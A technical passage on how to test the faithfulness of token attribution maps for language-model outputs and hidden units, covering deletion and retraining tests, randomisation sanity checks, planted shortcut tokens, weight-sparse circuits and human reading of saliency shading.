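Replacing a word with a fixed substitute and averaging over likely words define the word's absence differently. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only if the parts of the input are statistically independent, and words in a sentence rarely are. Take a unit that fires on "York" in "She moved to New York". A mask token may switch it off, but a language model will often fill the gap with "York" again, so the activation hardly changes. One method could therefore rank "York" first in the sentence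 and the other could rank it last. Masking tests how much the unit relies on the word as written, whereas averaging over likely words tests how much the word adds to what its context already suggests.

Some models have no suitable token. GPT-2 has neither a mask nor a padding token, so Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) used its end-of-sequence token in *Normalized AOPC*. This token separates unrelated documents in GPT-2's training, so placing it mid-sentence might weaken the influence of all the words before it. That would be especially misleading for a unit that depends on distant context.

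Tokenisation also affects the results of deletion. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "good" at the start of a text and "good" after a space, so deleting "not" from the text "not good" and tokenising again also changes the token for "good". Deleting the token for "not" directly avoids this, but the text then starts with a token that normally occurs only after another word. If a model splits "unwatchable" into "un" and "watchable", deleting "un" reverses the meaning. Since models split text differently, the top 20% of tokens can cover different words in two models even if their maps agree. Deleting whole words makes the comparison fairer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many programs replace tokens rather than delete them, to keep the length or the tokenisation stable.

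### Retraining on the reduced texts

One remedy is to train the model on the reduced texts so that they become familiar. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) mask the 10% of tokens ranked most important in every text, retrain the model, compute new maps, and mask another 10%, repeating until every token is masked. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall faster than with random masking.

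They recompute the maps because texts are redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a correct map might highlight only "great". Once "great" is removed, a retrained model can use "liked", so its accuracy stays high even though the map was right. A recomputed map will then highlight "liked".

The summary score is the area between the two accuracy curves divided by the area for a perfect map, whose first deletions would bring accuracy down to the level of fully masked text. A map no better than random scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. On SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset, integrated gradients scored 57% with RoBERTa but −14% with an LSTM. On a synthetic question-answering task with RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored −28% and the gradient norm scored 34%. No method was best throughout, so a good result on one model and task is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

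Retraining can also leak the label. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports the negative label, the word remains mostly in positive reviews, and a retrained model can learn that it indicates a positive review. Accuracy may then rise as the method masks more words. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a map look worse than it is.

### Models that accept masked words

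Another approach trains the model once, on texts with and without masks, and then tests that same model. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. But it raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered any more.

The deletion scores also changed. Hase and colleagues included a simple search that tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the search's comprehensiveness was 56 points on normally trained models and 32 on the specially trained ones. They explain that unfamiliar text makes it easier to find deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme. Much of a high score may therefore come from how the model reacts to unfamiliar text.

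The random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons, which isn't surprising, since it optimises the score directly. But a set of words can score well because a search found an unusual response from the model, so a high score may reveal little about how the model handles the original text.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained RoBERTa in a similar way, masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each batch. This did not reduce performance on normal text on any of 16 datasets. They also used a statistical test to check that the masked texts were familiar, comparing the model's internal activations on them with those on validation data. Masked texts often failed this test when the model was trained in the ordinary way.

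These are their results for film-review sentences, on the same percentage scale as in the retraining study:

| Method | Signed scores | Magnitudes only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | – | 40 |
| Gradient times input | −12 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 106 | 45 |
| Masking one token at a time | 171 | 55 |

Signed scores can exceed 100% because masking only the words that support the right answer can push the model to the wrong one, which is worse than having no text. Comparing the two columns directly is therefore unfair. In the first column, gradient times input did worse than random, which is worrying because it is the usual score for a token-to-unit map. It doesn't fail everywhere, since it reached 66% on one synthetic task. The failure also occurred with plain gradients in a model with normalisation layers, where the modified backward rules should help most.

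Masking one token at a time does best, but it computes its scores with the same operation the test uses. The test doesn't measure other strengths, such as how well a method estimates the effect of small changes.

### Scores that depend on the model

A perfect map's deletion score depends on the model. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four inputs, with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). When all inputs are 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the correct map. Deleting the inputs one by one, from the largest weight to the smallest, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. The average for the second model is higher, at 0.90, only because that model relies more heavily on a single input.

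The best possible average score also depends on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues compare $0.7(x_1 \wedge x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \wedge x_4)$, where each term needs both of its inputs, with a version where either input is enough. With all inputs at 1, the best possible average is 0.925 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Among real classifiers on the same data, it was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be good for the first model but poor for the second. They found eleven published studies that compared such scores across models without accounting for this.

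Their solution is to find the lowest and highest averages that any order of deletion can produce on the given text, and to report

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}} .$$

This changed the ranking of models in their experiments. It can't change which of two maps does better on a single text, because both scores go through the same formula, but it can change the average over many texts. On "not good", the lowest and highest averages for $h_2$ are both 0.5, so the formula gives 0/0 and the text can't be used to compare rankings for this unit.

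### Deletion tests on large language models

"Soft" deletion, which keeps each token with a probability that depends on its score, needs a different correction. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a map with higher scores then keeps more words. Suppose a map scores the two words of a text 0.8 and 0.4. Squaring the scores gives 0.64 and 0.16. The ranking is the same, but the first map keeps 60% of the words on average and the second keeps 40%. The first may look better in a sufficiency test just because the model receives more of the text.

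Huang and Chan raise all the scores in a map to the same power, chosen so that every map keeps the same expected share of words. This makes the two maps in the example identical. They tested several methods, including a new one, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their new method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was best for sufficiency.

Their soft deletion sets embeddings to zero. This doesn't fully remove a token from a model like Llama, because the token's position still receives some of the attention in the first layer. They therefore also run a version of the test that keeps all the attention weights from the original text. For maps that treat attention as fixed, this version checks whether the scores are accurate under that assumption. The ordinary version, which lets attention change, shows how much these maps miss by treating it as fixed.

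In the experiments of *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, the attribution ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the predicted tokens when the test deleted words, and for 78% when it added words back. The paper also measured how far the attribution scores were from adding up to the target. This error correlated only weakly with the results of the deletion tests (−0.26 and −0.22), so checking that the scores add up can't replace a test.

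Large models can also make up for missing words from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports that removing the most important sentences had only a limited effect on text about people, because the models could write plausible biographies without them. Similarly, a hidden unit that represents someone's profession might stay active after the word for that profession is deleted, if the model can recall the profession from the person's name.

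### Why hidden units are harder to test

All these problems also affect tests of token-to-unit maps, and hidden units add four more.

First, we read a unit's activation at a particular token, so deleting that token removes the place where we measure. If a neuron fires at "Texas" because of the word itself, we can't test the most important word by deleting it. Replacing the word keeps the position, but then we measure the unit at a mask or padding token, where it may behave differently than at any real word. Studies of outputs sometimes protect part of the text, as when Hase and colleagues never removed the question in question-answering tasks. Protecting the token where we read the unit is reasonable, but the test then covers only the influence of the context, which may be a small part of the total in early layers.

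Deletion also moves the remaining words. Suppose a convolutional unit covers the five words "though the plot is interesting" in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". If we delete "plot", the unit covers "movie though the is interesting". It has lost "plot" and gained "movie", and "though" and "the" are now multiplied by different weights. The change in activation combines all of these effects. Similarly, in a transformer, an attention head that attends to the previous word may attend to a different one after the deletion. For hidden units, replacing words is therefore usually better than deleting them, even if the replacement is unfamiliar.

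A class probability lies between 0 and 1, but activations have no common scale. Averaging raw drops over many units gives the most weight to the units with the largest activations. Dividing each drop by the original activation fails when that activation is close to zero. If an activation rises from 0.05 to 2 after a deletion, the relative drop is −39, and one such case can dominate an average. Edin and colleagues' normalisation is more suitable because multiplying a unit's activation by a constant doesn't affect the result.

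For a 12-word text, the exact version of that normalisation needs only 4,096 runs of the model to cover all its hidden units. Edin and colleagues try every order of deletion, and 12 words have about 479 million orders. But the activation after each step depends only on which words are missing, so the model needs to run only once for each possible set of missing words. Those runs give the activations of every unit, which is enough to work out each unit's lowest and highest averages.

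Retraining can't be used to test a hidden unit's map. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their retraining test evaluates a type of model rather than a specific trained one. That is a limitation for outputs too, but the retrained model still has a class called "negative". It has no neuron that we can identify with neuron 704 of the original, because the neuron with that number may now have an unrelated role. Training with masks has a milder form of the problem, since we can choose a unit after this training and test its maps, but the results don't carry over to the units of the original model or to an autoencoder trained on that model.

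One could instead train a second network to predict the unit's activation from masked text, leaving the original model unchanged. If the second network cannot predict the activation after we mask a map's top words, those words carried information about it that the rest of the text did not. But the second network may use clues that do not affect the unit. Hase and colleagues raise a similar objection to separate evaluation models for outputs.

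### What to decide before the test

With so many choices, it would be easy to find a version of the test that favours almost any map. A fair test of token-to-unit maps would fix at least the following before anyone sees the results:

1. The unit, the token at which to read it, and whether to use its value before or after the nonlinearity.
2. How to choose the texts, including some on which the unit is only moderately active.
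3. Whether to delete tokens or whole words, and which of them to protect.
4. Two or more kinds of replacement, with separate results for each.
5. How many words to remove at each step, and whether to recompute the map in between.
6. How to put different units on a common scale.
7. Which simple rankings the map has to beat.

Researchers can apply the familiarity check that Madsen and colleagues used on their masked models, comparing the activations after each replacement with those on ordinary text. If a mask token pushes a unit to a value it never takes on real sentences, the drop in activation is weak evidence about the original word.

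A random ranking is too weak to be the only comparison. Many units depend mostly on nearby words, so removing the closest words first may do well without any knowledge of the unit. A map should also beat this ranking and the map of another unit at the same position. Otherwise, it may only have identified words that affect the whole hidden state.

It also helps to test the size of the scores, not just their order. One way is to remove random sets of words, record the activations, and compare each change in activation with the change the map predicts. Because the sets don't depend on the map, the same few hundred runs of the model can be used for every unit and every attribution method, whereas deleting words in order of importance requires new runs for each map.

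## Comparing a map with what it should show

Deletion tests alter the text, and many of their problems come from the broken sentences that result. Another approach leaves the text unchanged and compares the map with something else, such as a map from a network with random weights, the map of another unit, a rule the model certainly follows, or a person's judgement.

### Random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the best-known check of this kind, for image classifiers. A map that explains a trained network should depend on what the network has learned, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map. The paper randomised the layers both cumulatively and one at a time with the others intact. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed this check and a related one with shuffled training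 labels. For some methods, maps that looked alike differed on numerical measures.

Guided backpropagation, which passes back only the positive part of the gradient at each ReLU, was one method that failed the check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failure may come from the choice of images. In a photograph with a single object, a random network may also respond mostly to that object, so its map can resemble the trained network's and both can be right. They made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. With both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients, the trained network's map highlighted the relevant object and the random network's map did not. So failing the check can be misleading if the inputs are too simple, and passing it doesn't show which of two methods is better.

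### Random weights in text classifiers

On text, the result of a randomisation test depends heavily on how one reduces a token's gradient to a single score. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised the weights of a BERT sentiment classifier from the top layer down and computed integrated gradients after each step. In their image model, the maps stayed similar because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the input, which reproduces the outlines in the picture whatever the weights are. In BERT, the median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero after the first step. They explain that positive and negative terms cancel when one sums over the embedding dimensions, so the total retains little of the embedding. They checked this on only ten texts.

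The embeddings can still affect a map that ignores the signs of the scores. Suppose one token's embedding is three times as long as another's, and the gradients for both have the same length and random directions. The longer embedding's dot product with its gradient will then be larger in magnitude about 80% of the time. Maps from two random networks would therefore often shade the same word most darkly, even though their signed scores are unrelated.

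Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used the gradient norm, which has no sign. They tested four pretrained transformers on four datasets. Their "untrained" model kept the pretrained transformer and had random weights only in the layers on top. For each text, they took the top quarter of tokens in two maps and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Two random maps would score about 14%. These are the averages over the 16 combinations:

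| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

With the gradient norm, a trained classifier's map was as similar to an untrained classifier's map as to a second trained classifier's map. This is partly because a token's score is $\lVert J_t^{\mathsf T} v\rVert$, where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the transformer's final state with respect to token $t$, and $v$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that state. Randomising the top layers changes only $v$. If the singular values of $J_t$ lie between 2 and 3 for "dull" and between 0.5 and 1 for "the", then "dull" ranks above "the" for every possible $v$. In such cases the map mainly shows which tokens affect the state rather than which ones the classifier uses. KernelSHAP depends more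 on the top layers because it uses masked versions of the text to estimate each token's signed effect on the output.

Zafar and colleagues also criticize the methods because their maps beat random scores in a deletion test on untrained models. This objection seems mistaken. An untrained model still computes a definite function of the text, and a correct map of that function should beat random scores. But the result does mean that a good deletion score isn't evidence that a map reflects anything the model has learned.

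In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), the same check distinguished trained from untrained models better. The average overlap was 36% between trained models and 20% between trained and untrained ones. With a training method designed to improve explanations, the figures were 49% and 20%. Overlap with an untrained model varies a lot between set-ups, so anyone who relies on a particular kind of map should run the check on it.

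A token-to-unit map doesn't depend on the weights above the unit, so randomising them correctly leaves the map unchanged. The randomisation check has to start with the unit's own incoming weights and work downward. Randomising only the incoming weights makes the unit respond to a random direction of the same hidden state. Comparing the maps before and after is then almost the same as comparing the maps of two different units, except that the randomised unit has no learned function. The maps should attribute the unit's value before the nonlinearity, because the randomised unit may be inactive.

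### Different units on the same text

A token-to-unit map should provide information about its particular unit. Some similarity between maps can be legitimate, because units in the same layer and at the same position share all the computation below them. Using the gradient norm makes their maps even more similar. In the example with "dull" and "the", "dull" ranks first for every unit that reads the state. The signed score $v\cdot(J_t x_t)$ doesn't force units to share a ranking, since a token can have a positive score for one unit and a negative score for another.

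To test whether units with similar maps really respond to the same tokens, one can replace each token in turn and record every unit's activation. If the replacements affect two units differently but their maps are the same, the method is not producing maps specific to each unit.

Some backward rules do this by design, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain. Under the $z^+$ rule, which ignores negative contributions, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix

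$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

where each row lists what one unit passes to the two units below it. Dividing the entries by 3 turns them into shares. The product of several such matrices gives the maps several layers down, with one row for each target:

| Layers | First unit's map | Second unit's map | Cosine between them | First unit's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 | 67% and 33% |
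| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 | 56% and 44% |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 | 52% and 48% |

The two units depend on their inputs in opposite proportions, but after three layers their maps are nearly identical. Each new row is a sum of positive multiples of the old rows, so its direction lies between theirs, and the range of directions shrinks with every layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of the layers' matrices converges to a matrix whose rows all point in the same direction, so that changing the target only rescales the map.

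Negative entries can prevent this, but they don't always. The rows of $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ are perpendicular and remain so in every power of the matrix. If we change both 1s in $A$ to −1, however, the cosines become −0.80, −0.976 and −0.997, so the two maps end up the same except for their sign.

Sixt and colleagues tested many methods on three image classifiers, using 200 images. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how similar the results became on the way down. These methods lost the target:

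- Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, which use the $z^+$ rule, and the version of relevance propagation that is equivalent to it
- relevance propagation with separate weights for positive and negative contributions, at the usual settings
- PatternAttribution, which adjusts the weights using correlations in the data
- guided backpropagation, Deconvolution and RectGrad, which remove negative values from the gradient itself

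DeepLIFT passed because its rule for linear layers lets negative weights flip the sign of relevance. When the researchers removed this sign change, DeepLIFT failed too. The basic rule of relevance propagation also preserved information about the target, as expected, since it is equivalent to gradient times input.

A check with random weights can miss the problem. One popular combination uses the basic rule in the top layers and a rule that loses information about the target in the layers below. When this combination was applied to one of the classifiers, randomising the weights changed how bright each region of the map was, but not the details within it.

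### Do the transformer rules lose the target?

RelP and AttnLRP probably don't have this weakness, because they keep the signs of the weights in linear layers. Attention weights are never negative, but treating them as constant doesn't make the whole chain non-negative, because the values they multiply pass through weight matrices with both positive and negative entries. Some versions of relevance propagation need checking because they give extra weight to positive contributions, which brings them closer to the $z^+$ rule.

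A simpler way to trace tokens through a transformer is to multiply the attention matrices of successive layers. These matrices have no negative entries. Their product doesn't depend on the unit, so every unit in a given hidden state gets the same map.

The route around each block slows the map's loss of dependence on the target but doesn't stop it. If half of the relevance bypasses each layer in the example above, the first unit's shares after three layers are 65% and 35% instead of 52% and 48%. After ten layers they are 51% and 49%. ResNet-50, one of the classifiers Sixt and colleagues tested, has such routes, and most of the modified rules still produced maps that didn't depend on the target. They did not test transformers, so the argument about RelP and AttnLRP rests on the form of the rules. Comparing the maps of a few hundred units on the same text would be an easy way to check it.

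### Planted words

A map can differ from unit to unit, change with the weights and still be wrong. To know what a map should show, researchers can train a model to follow a rule of their own. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to three datasets of film reviews and online comments, with three kinds of rule:

- **One token:** "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
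- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the first one determines the label.

Adding examples with planted rules made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that one token alone would not be enough to determine the label.

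They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts with planted tokens, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right half of the time. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the answers. A good map should put them at the top, and precision is the share of the one or two top places that they fill. These are the results for film-review sentences:

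| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

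The gradient norm was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one of two tokens. Gradient times input did well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because information can pass around each block. That may explain why the gradient norm did better for BERT, but not why gradient times input did worse.

Normalisation is a likely reason for the second. BERT normalises each token's vector before the first block. As with RMSNorm in Llama, gradient times input is close to zero when taken before this step, and in BERT this holds for each token separately. This would also explain why integrated gradients from zero gave the same precision as gradient times input in BERT, since only the length of the vectors changes along the path and every point gives almost the same ranking. With a mask token as the baseline,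 precision for the one-token rule rose from 0.29 to 0.71. A token-to-unit map in BERT would have the same problem unless one used RelP's rule for normalisation or took the gradient after the first normalisation.

The results come from a single training run per model, and the rules are simpler than most of what a classifier learns. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) tried both planted and natural patterns, grouping texts by the words with the highest gradient norms in BERT. With a planted two-token rule, one group contained exactly the 227 planted examples. However, grouping the texts by BERT's final hidden state worked equally well, so this was an easy test.

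The natural pattern was a numerical rating in the text of a film review, such as "3 out of 10". Of 2,500 reviews that the model classified as negative, 245 contained a rating. Almost all the reviews in the best group had one, but the group included only half of the 245. In most of the other reviews with ratings, at most one digit was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The map may have missed the rating, or the model may have relied on other words in those reviews. With a natural pattern, the map alone cannot distinguish these explanations, which is why planted rules are useful.

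### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Schütze and Roth, 2018) describes two tests in which the right answer is known without being planted. The first uses hybrid documents, which join pieces of texts from different classes, such as a message about hockey and one about medicine. If the model classifies the whole document as hockey, the highest-scoring word should come from the hockey piece. The second test uses models that predict whether a verb will be singular or plural. The highest-scoring word should then be the verb's subject.

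They recommend relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and their own variant of LIME. The first version of the paper, *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), also shows how much the results depend on the architecture. On hybrid newsgroup messages, the highest gradient norm was in the right piece 79% of the time for a convolutional network and 25% for an LSTM. On hybrid Yelp reviews, the figures were 68% and 67%.

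The right answers are less certain here than with planted rules. A model can choose the correct verb form because of another noun that happens to have the same number as the subject. A map that highlights this noun would be correct but would fail the test. Hybrid documents are safer because highlighting any word in the right piece counts as correct, but a word from the medical message could still push the model towards hockey.

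More importantly, all these tests define the correct map only for the output, not for any hidden unit. A model that has learned the token-in-context rule might have one neuron for "#0", one for the third token and one for the combination, or it might spread the rule over hundreds of neurons. Knowing that two tokens determine the label therefore doesn't tell us which of them should appear in a given neuron's map. The matching rate of Yuan and colleagues has the same limitation because it also checks only the class.

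### Units with known functions

We can know what a unit does by setting the network's weights by hand. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) did this for small LSTMs that perfectly solved simple tasks with artificial languages. All five attribution methods it tested gave wrong maps for these networks. One could test maps of the cells in the same way, since the designer chose every cell's role. But hand-built networks may differ a lot from trained ones, so a method that fails on them could still work in practice.

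Trained models with very few connections are a better source of units whose function is known. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Because the models have so few connections, the researchers could work out from the weights what some units compute.

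Researchers traced how one model closes a string with the matching single or double quote. Near the input, unit 985 detects an opening quote of either type, and unit 460 is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the current position. The map of the unit that receives this copy should therefore have its highest score at the opening quote, however many tokens ago the string began, so an error would be easy to see.

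In another model, unit 1249 tracks how deeply Python lists are nested. An attention head with almost equal weights averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far, so the unit's activation is roughly proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. If there are two opening brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.2. With attention fixed, a map should give each opening bracket 0.1 and every other token zero. Replacing an ordinary token with another ordinary token doesn't change the average, but deleting one raises it to about 0.22 because there are fewer tokens. Replacement and deletion tests can therefore give different results for this unit and both be correct.

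The next step is harder for some attribution methods. A second head uses the nesting depth as its query and attends strongly to the list only if the depth is high enough. Its output to unit 1079 indicates that the model should close two brackets. The opening brackets affect this output through the attention weights, so a method that treats those weights as constant, as RelP does, should miss the brackets' influence. Letting gradients through the softmax may not help much, because the head is almost fully on or off. Replacing a bracket and rerunning the model should reveal the effect.

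Gao and colleagues tested their account of these units by replacing the activation of every unit outside each circuit with its average. The model could still do the task. When they removed only the units in the circuit, performance became much worse. Their account of the bracket circuit also predicted two mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment led the model to close two brackets when only one was open, and a very long nested list led it to close one instead of two. None of this evidence comes from saliency maps, so using these units to test maps would not be circular.

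The main limitation is that the researchers are confident about what these units do only on the task they studied. Some of the units also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the test texts would have to come from that task. The models are also small, and weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. A method that works on units with a few connections may not work on a Llama neuron with thousands. But if a method failed on such simple units, that would be strong evidence against it. The weights and circuits are public, so the test requires no new training.

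### Human judgement

For many text datasets, people have marked the words that justify each label, and researchers score a map by how well it agrees with these marks. But the marks show why a person would choose the label, and the model may rely on other words. On newsgroup messages with human marks, the word with the highest gradient norm was a marked word 74% of the time for the convolutional network of Poerner and colleagues and 7% of the time for their LSTM. Either the LSTM's maps are worse or the LSTM relies on different words, and we can't tell which from the marks alone. The LSTM's maps also scored much lower on hybrid messages, which suggests that the maps are at least partly responsible for the low agreement.

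For hidden units, such marks are even less useful. A neuron that responds to British spelling may help to classify a film review, but nobody would mark "favourite" or "centre" as a reason to call the film bad. People could instead mark the words that fit a description of the neuron, but that would test whether the map agrees with the description, which may be wrong.

People's judgement also affects how they read a map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences each, with the words shaded by importance, and asked them to rate a particular word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The importance scores were random, so a reader who only reported the shading would not rate long words higher than short ones.

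In the 7,500 answers, the shading influenced the ratings, but so did several irrelevant properties of the text. People rated short words as less important and gave higher ratings when the sentence was short or the sentiment was strong. Capital letters, a word's position and grammatical role, and how many sentences the reader had already seen also affected the ratings. Word length had a significant effect in two further studies, one on fact-checking in German and one with real integrated gradients. With so many answers, even small effects can be statistically significant, so these biases don't mean that readers ignore the shading.

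*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used longer texts from Wikipedia and again found effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and the number of sentences a reader had seen. These effects appeared both with random scores and with scores from SHAP, a family of methods that includes KernelSHAP. The paper also found that a word's immediate neighbors affect how important it seems.

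The effect of word length may come from the shading, because a ten-letter word has five times as much coloured area as a two-letter word. Someone looking for a negation neuron could easily overlook "not" beside a long adjective with the same score. Schuff and colleagues found that showing the scores as bars instead of shading removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted errors reduced the effect of having seen many sentences. Bars or printed numbers are probably safer for maps of hidden units, where the reader often has no idea what to expect.
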